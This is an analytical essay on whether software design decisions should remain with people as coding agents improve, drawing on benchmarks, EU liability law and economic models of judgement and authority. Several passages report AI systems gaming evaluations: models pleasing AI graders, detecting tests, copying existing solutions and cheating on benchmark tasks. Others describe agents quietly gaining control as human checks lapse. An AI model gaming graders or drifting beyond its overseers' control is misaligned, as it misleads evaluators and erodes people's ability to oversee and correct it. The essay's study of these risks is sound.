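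When people say that a decision should stay with people, they may mean that AI can't make it, that AI doesn't yet make it well, or that AI shouldn't make it even if it would do so well. Improvements in AI can show the first two claims to be wrong, but not the third, which is about what AI should be allowed to do.

AI can evidently make at least some architectural decisions. In November 2026, an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes how the model coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop, with its own core, drivers, file storage and windows. The agents must have made many decisions about how those parts fit together, but this doesn't show whether the design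 is good or how it would hold up after five years of changes.

### Sorting decisions by criticality

The EuroPLoP group also agreed that people should oversee a decision more closely the higher its criticality, which combines uncertainty and cost of change. One participant would accept things without fully understanding them if it was possible to estimate how far the damage could spread. Another didn't mind not knowing how a component worked inside if its behaviour could be measured from outside. The web shop's receipt program might be such a component, because a developer can compare the number of receipts with the number of orders without reading the code.

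However, somebody still has to spot the critical decisions among hundreds of others. People can't do all of this sorting by hand, and there is some evidence that agents have been bad at it too.

Kakran, Miryala and Vaidyanathan (2026), in *Agents as Architecture Evaluators*, had agents evaluate architectures using two established methods and compared their work with 39 published evaluations by human teams. In both methods, a team imagines things that might happen to a system, such as a surge in traffic or a new requirement, and works out how the design would handle them. The more demanding method typically takes people three or four person-weeks, but the agents finished it in a few minutes for at most about $0.40.

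The agents found many risks, including one that the human evaluators of a missile-defence simulator had not reported. But they listed trivial risks next to critical ones and often prioritised minor details over structural problems. Two of the researchers graded the reports. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind today's, but the test was also easier than real practice because the agents worked from tidy summaries rather than a company's scattered documents.

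Agents have also misjudged their own uncertainty. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026) asked them to design computer hardware and predict how each design would perform before a simulator measured it. The median error was 81–99%, depending on the agent. Each agent also gave a range for its prediction, and the measured result fell inside that range at most 22% of the time. Predicting hardware performance is a different problem from structuring a web shop, and newer models may do better. Still, an agent this overconfident would make decisions on its own that it should bring to a person.

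A team can avoid relying on the agent's estimates by deciding in advance which kinds of change need a person's approval. The shop could require approval for any change to stored data, payments or public links. This rule would cover the choice of identifier format, but it would also interrupt people over some harmless changes.

### Facts that nobody wrote down

Suppose the shop's owner plans to sell the wholesale side of the business next spring and has told only the accountant. A developer asks an agent to add wholesale prices. The agent reads the code, finds a table of retail prices, and adds the wholesale prices to it. The design is sensible given the information the agent had, but the buyer will want the wholesale system on its own, and separating it from the retail system could take months.

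The EuroPLoP participants argued for leaving decisions to people who know the organisation, because good designs depend on facts about plans, budgets and staff. Many of those facts aren't written down, and an agent can use only what it can read. Kakran and colleagues likewise concluded that their agents couldn't recommend realistic changes without information about a company's budget and what its team could do.

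Such facts clearly matter, but companies can write them down by recording the reasons for decisions, and they can let agents search meeting notes and chat messages. On the Claude Code team, engineers with a question about a change used to look for the person who wrote it. They now ask Claude first, partly because it can draw on more data. Claude also helps with nearly every change there, so the name on a change is less informative than it used to be.

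Missing information may explain some of what looks like poor judgement. When Kakran and colleagues gave agents little background, the agents often produced generic requirements that would suit any system. They did noticeably better when the input included concerns that the original stakeholders had raised.

Not everything relevant will be written down. The sale is confidential, so the owner has a good reason to keep it out of a searchable archive. Other facts go unrecorded because nobody realises they matter, such as the warehouse staff's habit of reading urgency from the first digit of an order number. An agent could uncover some of these by asking, but most agents ask few questions.

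But people face the same limits. The developer in this example doesn't know about the sale either, and neither would an architect who joined last week. An agent with access to the company's records might know more about the business than any single employee. So the argument shows only that agents decide badly when they lack information, not that they can't or shouldn't decide. Better models will probably search more thoroughly and ask better questions, though no model can use a fact that the company withholds.

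Even when only a person knows the relevant fact, they may not need to make the decision themselves. The owner could tell the agent "we may want to run wholesale separately one day" and leave the design to it.

### Saying what the software is for

Whether a design is good depends on what people want from it. The shop could keep each customer's browsing history for years to recommend products, or delete it after a month to protect their privacy. An engineer can say what each option would cost and how to build it. But someone has to decide how much the shop should value sales against privacy, because engineering skill can't settle that question.

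One response is that agents can often work out what people want without being told. Several recent tests measure this. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept an agent's change, not just whether the change works. *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) describes a harder version, released in October. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The grading covers things the request may not mention, such as reusing the project's existing code or fixing the same bug in a second place when the request mentions only the first.

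Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, according to Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*. A change earns points for each item on a weighted list but gets none if it fails an essential requirement, so a score of 49.1% doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 49.1% of the changes. The scores suggest that the best models still miss a good deal of what an experienced maintainer expects. Cognition, which makes its own coding agent, Devin, reports from that work that models still have trouble inferring what users want and foreseeing the long-term effects of a change.

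Weaker models fell further behind on the new version, which has larger tasks and stricter requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 54.6% on the previous version to 45.5%, and Grok 4.7 from 47.6% to 28.6%. The stronger models seem to have improved at inferring unstated requirements, or at least at handling larger changes, since the new version tests both.

Even the strongest models have progressed unevenly. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi judged that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted it to do. This is one commentator's impression, though the same post says most of the feedback on the model was negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make the new models pleasant to work with.

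Another response is that people often don't know what they want until they see it. The Claude Code team once wrote a six-month plan that was out of date by the third month. The team has now largely moved away from design documents and instead builds prototypes, gives them to colleagues and acts on their reactions. On this view, it makes little sense to insist that someone state the purpose first.

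Like rework, choosing by prototype helps only with what people can see, so it could favour visible benefits over less visible harms. The owner may like a prototype's personal recommendations without seeing that they rely on five years of browsing history, or that some customers would object.

Inferring each person's wishes, even perfectly, also doesn't settle which should come first when they conflict. The warehouse may want to see orders on hold so that it can set the goods aside, while the accountant wants to exclude them from the day's sales. An agent might find a design that suits both, such as two lists. If no design does, someone has to decide whose wishes come first. The owner could let the agent decide, but the owner and customers would have to live with the result, which is a reason for them to keep the choice.

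The argument from purpose therefore rests on two claims. The first is that agents don't yet infer people's wishes well enough to fill in every detail, which should matter less as models improve. The second is that people should choose between conflicting aims, and better models do little to change that. But the second claim doesn't cover every architectural decision. Once the shop's owner has decided to delete browsing history after a month, the argument gives no reason for a person to choose the database. It also leaves the choice between aims to the owner, who may know nothing about software.

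### Learning what good design is

Developers train coding models partly by having them attempt tasks and rewarding attempts that pass automatic tests. *How can we tell good AI from bad?*, a column in The Straits Times, puts the general idea as "If you can measure it, you can automate it". A test can check within seconds whether a receipt has the right total, but it may take years to find out whether it was wise to keep orders and customers in separate databases, and by then many other things will have changed. If models learn fastest from quick, clear results, they should be better at writing code than at designing systems.

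*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. For example, a team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. But when Kapoor and colleagues tested whether leading agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Designing software may be more or less open-ended than writing research papers, so this evidence may not apply equally to it.

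Direct evidence about software design is thinner. *ArchBench* (Adnan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks overwhelmingly test whether code is correct, which makes it hard to compare models on architecture. *SAKE* (Santilli, Daghero and Moghaddam, 2026) tested textbook knowledge by giving 11 models 2,154 multiple-choice questions about architecture, and found high accuracy overall, with marked gaps in some areas. But a model that knows the advantages of a queue can still put one where the shop doesn't need it.

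Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* comes closer to testing this kind of judgement. It has 100 tasks from twelve open-source projects, with instructions that read like a message from a colleague. A "basic" pass means that the code works. A "tasteful" pass also requires code that isn't bloated, follows the project's habits and compares reasonably well with an expert's solution. Dividing the second figure by the first shows how often working code was also acceptable in quality:

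| Model | Code works | Code works and passes the quality checks | Share of working code that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |

Both companies' models have improved on both measures, and the quality of working code has risen, though unevenly, since Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. On this test, at least, the gap between Opus's two pass rates shrank from about 29 percentage points to about 23. Models have also improved on larger design tasks. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reported that Fable 5 passed 45.0% of the tasks that involve designing and building a feature, compared with 33.3% for Opus 4.8.

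These results may partly reflect skill at pleasing the graders. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judge the quality of the code, and a solution needs only a score above 2 out of 5 on each scale. Snorkel AI set these thresholds by comparison with human reviewers. But a model can learn what AI graders like without learning what makes a system easy to maintain, and the review of GPT-6.2 Astra criticised it for being very good at this. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. In 49% of Fable 5's runs, Ehrenberg found signs that the model had detected the test, often while it was looking for an existing solution to copy. Snorkel AI responded by restricting internet access and leaving out tasks on which a leading model had cheated successfully.

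Even a perfect grader of this kind would assess a change only as it stands on the day someone submits it. To find out how a design ages, researchers can compress years of changes into hours. SlopCodeBench does this by having agents repeatedly extend their own earlier code. Orlanski and colleagues found that agents' programs passed all the tests of a step's core functions 65% of the time at the start of a problem and 36% at the end, while the average cost of a step more than doubled. The models they tested date from spring 2026 or earlier. More importantly for this argument, the benchmark turned a slow consequence of design choices into a score that developers could train on. LibraryDesignBench, another test that Snorkel AI lists, similarly has agents design libraries for other agents to use. Opus 5.5 leads it with 48.9%.

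Simulations still test a design only against changes that somebody thought of. A benchmark can include a move from one currency to five, but the shop may instead open a second warehouse or be bought by a competitor. If a model learned to design for the changes simulated in its training, it might add complexity that the shop never needs.

People also learn about design slowly. An architect who spends five years on each system will see eight in a 40-year career, and never sees how the rejected designs would have turned out. Ralph Johnson doubted that people get early decisions right more often than other decisions. The benchmarks can't show whether experts are better at design, because they use experts' solutions as the standard.

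FrontierCode 2.0 provides some evidence that experts make mistakes. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted. Cognition reports that its audits frequently found subtle problems in those original changes, and that in one case an agent found a security flaw, which the company reported to the project.

The lack of quick feedback is thus a reason to think that agents don't yet design well, but it offers little support for keeping design human permanently. Progress in AI could weaken this argument more than any other considered here. The evidence that agents fall short today is still fairly strong, since the best model falls short on about six in ten of Snorkel AI's tasks. Different models also succeed on different tasks. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, found that three leading models each passed 33 tasks, but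 all three passed only 13 of the same tasks, and together they passed 55 different ones. A team could have all three attempt a design, but a person or another system would then have to recognise the good one.

### Answering for the result

When software causes harm, someone has to explain what happened, put it right and perhaps pay for the damage. An AI system has no money, and nobody knows how to punish one in a way that would satisfy a victim. A EuroPLoP participant speaking as a lawyer wanted a human "who is accountable and who I can punish". The group concluded that a person must always be accountable, and many people infer from this that a person must make the decisions.

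People often answer for decisions they didn't make, so that inference doesn't hold. The shop's owner is responsible to customers for the developers' choices, including those the owner never hears about. Two current rules about software also separate making a decision from answering for it.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Suppose the shop releases a phone app, and a faulty update deletes a customer's family photos. The customer can claim compensation from the company that made the app by proving the defect, the damage and the link between them, without proving that anyone was careless. The company can't avoid liability by showing that an agent wrote the update, but the directive doesn't require a person to have designed it. The directive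 doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a customer whom the shop charged twice would have to rely on other law.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed outside any commercial activity, so volunteer projects need their own rules. The Linux kernel allows contributions written with AI. Each contribution carries a "Signed-off-by" line certifying that the contributor has the right to submit the code, and the kernel's guidelines forbid agents from adding that line. The person submitting the code must review everything the AI generated and take full responsibility for it. These rules require more of people than the directive does, because someone has to read the code. But a contributor can still let an agent choose the whole design and follow the rules by reading it carefully and signing it.

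A better version of the argument is that holding people responsible for things they can't control is unfair and not very useful. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) discusses this problem in connection with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. It cites a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the overseer could become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures no overseer could realistically have prevented. Most coding agents probably don't count as high-risk under the Act, but a developer who signs for the work of 20 agents without knowing about most of their decisions could end up in the same position, giving customers someone to blame without making the software safer.

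One EuroPLoP participant thought that people wouldn't accept a single person being held responsible for a huge system. The participant argued that either the AI's supplier would have to pay for any damage, or the company using the AI would need enough staff to oversee it properly.

For proper oversight, people need the information, time and authority to refuse decisions that could do serious harm, but they don't need to make every decision themselves. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that an agent should ask a person before taking an action that nobody can undo, and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. In the shop, an agent could wait for permission to delete the old order table while it finishes the new order page. Asking a person would then delay less work, so a company would have less reason to cut back on oversight.

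Accountability is therefore a reason not to let AI make some decisions without a person who can stop it, however well it would make them. Better models would cause harm less often, but customers would still need someone to compensate them when things went wrong. This argument could weaken if the makers of agents accepted liability for bad designs, as the EuroPLoP participants imagined by analogy with driverless cars, because the shop would then have less financial reason to keep a person involved. But a customer who had lost ten years of photos might still expect someone at the shop to explain why.

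## What happens to the value of judgement

People may keep some decisions without being paid much for making them. The Decoder's *AI agents aren't replacing software engineering but expanding it far beyond code* reports an optimistic view from researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo, who think that as low-level work gets cheaper, deciding what is worth building becomes the scarce skill. Simple arithmetic partly supports their view.

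### When deciding takes most of the time

Suppose people spend 30 days of a 100-day project deciding what to build and how, and the other 70 on execution. If agents make execution ten times faster, it takes 7 days and the whole project takes 37. The project is then about 2.7 times as fast (100 ÷ 37), and deciding takes up about 81% of the time (30 ÷ 37). Even if execution took no time, the project would still take 30 days, so faster execution alone could never make it more than about 3.3 times as fast.

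The result changes if AI also speeds up deciding, for instance by comparing designs:

| | Deciding | Execution | Whole project | Speed-up | Share spent deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 days | 70 days | 100 days | – | 30% |
| Execution 10 times faster | 30 days | 7 days | 37 days | 2.7 times | 81% |
| Deciding also 2 times faster | 15 days | 7 days | 22 days | 4.5 times | 68% |
| Deciding also 10 times faster | 3 days | 7 days | 10 days | 10 times | 30% |

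Deciding takes a larger share of the time only if it speeds up less than execution does. As long as it does, quick decisions are worth more than they used to be. Halving the time spent deciding would once have shortened the project by 15%, from 100 days to 85, but with fast execution it shortens the project by 41%, from 37 days to 22.

But when execution takes less work, many bad decisions also waste less of it. If the web shop's team builds a loyalty scheme that nobody wants, it wastes 7 days of execution instead of 70. Even if the team does 2.7 times as many projects and is wrong at the same rate, it wastes about 19 days for every 70 it used to waste. This saving doesn't apply to mistakes that do harm beyond the wasted work, such as storing times without a time zone, and the team now has more chances to make those. So judgement should gain value mainly where decisions remain hard to reverse.

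People can also use the time they save to make better decisions. The economists Gans and Goldfarb model jobs in which the qualities of the different tasks multiply, so poor work on one task lowers the quality of the whole job. If a design scores 0.6 and the code 0.9, the result is 0.54. If an agent writes equally good code and the developer uses the free time to raise the design to 0.8, the result is 0.72. In their model, workers' income can rise when machines take over part of a job, because the remaining tasks become more valuable.

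Whether a company still needs as many developers depends on how much software it wants. If its developers work 2.7 times as fast, it can do the same projects with 37% of the staff. TPRI (2026), a research institute at Boston University, argues that in the past, cheaper software increased demand so much that the number of developers grew. Gans is more cautious in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. If AI does 90% of lawyers' work, lawyers might do the other 10% better and attract more clients, or there might be less work and fewer lawyers.

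### Knowing what an outcome is worth

Some economists use "judgement" in a narrower sense. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, divide decision-making into prediction, which is estimating the facts, and judgement, which is working out what each action would be worth given those facts. They give the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment.

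The web shop faces a similar choice when an order has a 10% chance of being fraudulent. A genuine order earns €20 and a fraudulent one loses €200, so accepting it is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = −€2 on average, and the shop should refuse. But if a genuine customer who is turned away never comes back, the shop loses another €50 in future profit. Refusing then costs 0.9 × 50 = €45 on average, so the shop should accept. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the decision changes with the judgement about what a refusal costs.

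In the basic version of their model, prediction is worthless without judgement, because someone who can't tell when a risk is worth taking always takes the safe option. Prediction usually makes judgement more valuable, since people can concentrate on the situation they are actually in. The exception is someone who judges so efficiently that, without prediction, they would work through every situation in advance. Such a person gains less from prediction as their judgement improves, because prediction only saves them work.

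Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people could exercise judgement, because AI could not work out what people value. That assumption is weaker now that agents can infer many unstated preferences, though they still miss many.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, add another skill, "opportunity judgement", which is the ability to notice something worth improving. In each round of work, a person notices an opportunity with probability γ and gains M by acting on it. The work ends when they fail to notice one. The expected total gain is:

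*V = γM ÷ (1 − γ)*

A developer with γ = 0.5 gains M in total, while one with γ = 0.8 gains 4M. If a coding agent triples M, their gains rise to 3M and 12M, so the gap grows from 3M to 9M. The tool replaces skill at implementation but makes the ability to notice opportunities more valuable. Agrawal and colleagues therefore expect that inequality may fall at first, as weaker programmers catch up on implementation, and rise later, as differences in judgement matter more.

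This assumes that AI does not change γ. If agents noticed opportunities so well that both developers had γ = 0.9, the gap would disappear. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that generative AI also provides some of this judgement, so the prediction for programmers depends on how much of it agents will provide.

### Who handles the exceptions

In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano proposed a theory of why organisations form hierarchies of knowledge. In his theory, less knowledgeable "workers" handle routine problems and pass the exceptions up to "solvers", whose time is too scarce to spend on routine work. In a software team, a junior developer might fix most bugs alone and ask a senior colleague about the rest.

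Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to this theory. They find that its effects depend on how much it knows and whether it can work alone:

| Kind of AI | Effect on people's work | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone and knows as much as a routine worker | Moves some people from routine work into solving problems | The most knowledgeable people gain, and the least knowledgeable lose |
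| Works alone and knows as much as a solver | Moves some solvers into routine work | Both the most and the least knowledgeable people gain |
| Can only advise | Helps people with hard problems without competing for routine work | The least knowledgeable people gain most |

Early versions of Copilot only suggested code, so they were closest to the AI that can only advise, whereas coding agents work alone. If the theory is right, studies showing that early assistants helped novices most are a poor guide to the effects of agents. An agent with a junior developer's knowledge would favour senior developers, but a more knowledgeable one would threaten less expert seniors, such as those whose main value is answering colleagues' questions about a framework.

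The theory also relies on exceptions reaching someone who can solve them. A junior developer who is stuck usually knows it, but agents often guess without noticing that there was a question. A senior developer may then have to look for the exceptions, which uses up the time the hierarchy was supposed to save.

### Which part of the job disappears

*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two jobs that computers changed over about four decades. Software took over filing and basic arithmetic from accounting clerks, leaving them with harder work such as resolving discrepancies. Their wages rose by 39% and employment fell by 32%, because fewer people could do the remaining work. Inventory clerks lost their hardest work, tracking stock and calculating prices, and kept the counting and stocking. More people could now do the job, so employment rose by 175% and wages fell by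 13%. In MIT Sloan's account of the research, Thompson gives taxi drivers as another example. Satellite navigation replaced their knowledge of the streets, which led to lower pay and many more drivers.

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. When the expertise a job required rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18%.

They also point out that basic coding may be an inexpert task for a senior engineer but an expert one for a junior. If agents take it over, the theory predicts higher pay for seniors, because their remaining work is harder on average. If juniors have a separate job, that job should become easier to enter and pay less. But if employers treat both as one occupation, removing basic coding raises the standard for everyone, and juniors may not get hired.

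### A task but not a wage

A common argument for optimism relies on comparative advantage, the principle that everyone should do the work for which they give up the least other work. Suppose that in an hour an agent can settle 10 design questions or write 100 functions, while a person can settle 2 questions or write 4 functions. The agent is faster at both, but it gives up 10 functions for each question it settles, while the person gives up only 2. As long as the agent's time is limited, it should write functions and the person should settle design questions.

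This gives the person useful work, but it doesn't guarantee good pay. The agent could settle the person's two questions in 12 minutes. If an hour of the agent's time costs €50, nobody has a reason to pay the person more than €10 an hour for equally good answers. If the agent's price falls to €5 an hour, that limit falls to €1. Long before that, the person would probably look for other work, and briefing them could cost more than their answers were worth.

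The limit doesn't apply to answers that agents can't give, or to customers who insist on an accountable person. That could make judgement very valuable, but engineers wouldn't necessarily benefit. For example, the shop's owner can choose between sales and customers' privacy without hiring anyone.

Comparative advantage also changes as AI improves. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) note that AI can speed up, simplify or fully automate a task, which raises the question of how quickly workers can retrain. Autor and Thompson take seriously the possibility that machines will make human expertise economically worthless. People could still have useful things to do then, but most would need an income from something other than their skills.

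### What the job market shows

The strongest evidence of a change concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and ranked occupations by AI exposure, roughly how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with or do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier.

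Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Young workers' employment fell in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice.

This fits Ide and Talamàs's prediction for an AI with a routine worker's knowledge, but it fits Autor and Thompson's theory less well. If AI had made young people's jobs easier to enter, more of them should have been working, and for lower pay, but fewer were working and base pay had barely changed. A higher standard for the whole occupation or weaker demand for beginners' work would explain the fall in hiring.

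AI may not be the cause of the gap. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google attributed the earlier version of the finding to interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept growing long after rates peaked. But they also report that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and that it is smaller in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect. The gap remains when they leave out computer occupations, so it isn't specific to software.

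*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a study from the US Federal Reserve, found that employment in programming-heavy occupations kept growing after ChatGPT's release, but much more slowly. The Decoder reports that the growth rate nearly halved. The study also found that slower growth in the industries where programmers work didn't explain the slowdown.

Job advertisements suggest that employers want experience. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job site, classified 69.3% of US software development postings in the first quarter of 2026 as senior, compared with about 14% of postings in all occupations. But a year earlier, Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) found that the share of tech postings explicitly for beginners was small and fairly stable, even as the total shrank. Senior and other tech postings began falling in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released. They have partly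 recovered, though software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level in June 2026.

There is less evidence that employers now pay extra for judgement. Advertised pay for software jobs was growing by only about 2.1% a year at the end of 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's chart, although the growth rate was trending upward. That average covers all levels of seniority, so it could hide a larger rise for senior engineers. So far, employers' preference for experience is clearer in their hiring than in pay.

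### Where experienced engineers come from

Engineers have usually learned to make large decisions by making small ones. A junior developer who copies the same database query into eleven screens of a web shop, and later has to correct every copy, learns why only one part of the program should read the order tables. If agents write and correct the queries, the shop may get its screens sooner, but the developer doesn't learn this.

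*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models learning on the job as an exchange between generations. Novices work for experts and in return gain knowledge that the experts can't fully put into words. If AI lets experts do more alone, they have less reason to take on novices.

Companies might train too few people, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose training a junior costs €60,000, and a trained engineer later brings in €100,000 more than their pay. If half leave for competitors, the company gains €50,000 on average for each junior it trains. Training was worthwhile when the junior's routine work was worth €30,000, because that reduced the net cost to €30,000. If an agent now does that work for almost nothing, training costs the full €60,000 and the company loses money. The industry as a whole would still gain, because the engineers who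 leave are just as useful elsewhere. Juniors could accept lower pay in exchange for training, but only if they could still live on it.

Companies can avoid the problem for a while by hiring people other companies trained. Fortune describes "experience creep", in which tech companies fill jobs with more experienced workers at entry-level salaries. Not every company can do this for long if few train beginners.

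Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) tested whether AI help interferes with learning. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone built two features with Trio and then took a quiz. One group coded by hand, and the other had an AI assistant that could see their code and write a correct solution on request.

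The engineers with AI scored 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need when they check an agent's code. The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this could have been chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter:

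| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code, handed over more and more, or relied on it to fix errors | 12 | Below 40% |
| Asked about concepts, asked for explanations with the code, or questioned it about the code afterwards | 12 | 65% or higher |

These groups are small, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The quiz also came straight after the work and covered one library, so it didn't test broader decisions such as how to structure a shop. Still, the overall comparison was randomised, and its result is awkward for Anthropic, which supported the research and sells a coding agent. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) says agents would probably have a larger effect than the assistant in the experiment.

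### Learning by directing agents

People may not need to write code to learn judgement. Most programmers today learned to design software without first learning to write machine instructions. A junior developer with agents could build the receipt feature both with and without a queue in one afternoon, then turn off the mail service and see how each version behaves. Architects have rarely been able to compare designs this way. In Anthropic's usage data, people who knew their subject did well with agents whatever their job title, so some of the relevant judgement may come from outside programming.

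*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test. In the study, 54 computer science students built a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their files. Others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code and extended it without the agent.

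Students with the agent built better pages faster but understood them much less. Novices with the agent did as well as experts on the first task, but their answers showed weaker understanding. The agent group extended their pages slightly more successfully, but only because they started from better code. Among students whose first pages were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. Students who pasted in the instructions or automatically accepted edits tended to understand least.

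The experiment used GPT-4.1, an old model. The students didn't know anyone would ask about their code, so they had little reason to study it. The experiment also measured how well they understood one small program, not whether months of directing agents would improve their designs. But it suggests that approving an agent's work teaches people less than doing the work, unless they make an effort to understand it.

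In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 19 of 20 interviewees reported learning about unfamiliar work before delegating it, most often by asking AI to explain it. One interviewee had built a project with unfamiliar tools and could check its behavior but not its code. In the accompanying survey, 64.2% of respondents named loss of skill as a problem.

The way a tool divides the work may matter more than whether people use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial with about a thousand school mathematics students, in which a plain GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered later scores without AI by 17%. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication while AI assessed and guided them, and their skills improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures. Neither trial involved software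 engineering, but a team could divide design work as the second trial did. A junior developer would choose how to send the shop's receipts and explain why, and the agent would look for cases in which the design fails before writing any code.

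## How the boundary moves without being noticed

A team can assign design choices to its developers and find a year later that agents are making them. Suppose the web shop requires a developer to approve every change to its database. In January the developer works out what each proposed change will do to old orders, and sends one in five back. By December agents propose ten times as many changes, so the developer only reads each title and checks that the tests passed before approving. The rule hasn't changed, and everyone at the shop would still say that developers decide how to store the data, but in practice agents now decide.

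In an unnoticed shift, the AI gains effective control over a class of decisions, while the official right to decide and people's account of who decides stay the same. People don't take this control back because they don't know they have lost it. With deliberate delegation, somebody knows about the change. If the owner announces that agents may set retry limits from now on, the owner can say what the agents control, limit it and take it back.

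### Who decides when only one side is informed

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish "formal authority", the right to decide, from "real authority", effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, for example, but top executives may dominate the board and in turn rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. They attribute the difference between formal and real authority to who has the information.

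In their model, a boss and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, which look alike at first. (Economists call the two parties the principal and the agent, but the subordinate here is a person.) Some projects would be so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. With some effort, the boss learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. What happens next depends on who succeeded:

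- If the boss is informed, the boss picks the project that is best for the boss, whatever the subordinate wants.
- If only the subordinate is informed, the subordinate proposes a favourite and the boss accepts it, since it is better than nothing on average and the boss can't identify a better one.
- If neither is informed, nothing happens.

The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e. If e is 0.9 and the boss is informed 80% of the time, the subordinate has real authority in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. If the boss is informed only 20% of the time, that rises to 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. The subordinate's control has quadrupled, although the boss can still overrule any proposal and no rule has changed.

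E can fall without anyone deciding to lower it. In the model, it falls when the boss has more subordinates, because they compete for the boss's attention, and when a decision is urgent, because waiting for more information costs money. A developer who supervises several agents before a deadline faces both conditions.

### When losing control does harm

Whether this matters depends on how closely the two sides' aims agree. Aghion and Tirole measure this with a congruence term, α, which is the share of the boss's best possible result that the subordinate's favourite project delivers on average. Leaving aside the cost of effort, the boss can expect this share of the best result:

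*E + (1 − E) × e × α*

With e still at 0.9, the fall in E has very different effects:

| Congruence (α) | Result when E = 0.8 | Result when E = 0.2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

In the top row, the time saved on checking could easily be worth more than the loss. This is probably true of function names, where an agent's choice is usually as good as the developer's. The bottom rows are more like choices that depend on something the agent doesn't know, such as the owner's plan to sell the wholesale business.

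In the model, people also check less as their subordinates improve, because the benefit of a little more checking is proportional to 1 − αe. This factor falls from 0.70 when α is 0.5 and e is 0.6 to 0.19 when both are 0.9. So a developer who checks a better agent less may be acting sensibly. Problems arise when the developer judges α from visible results, such as page layouts, and assumes it is just as high for decisions about how long the shop keeps customers' data.

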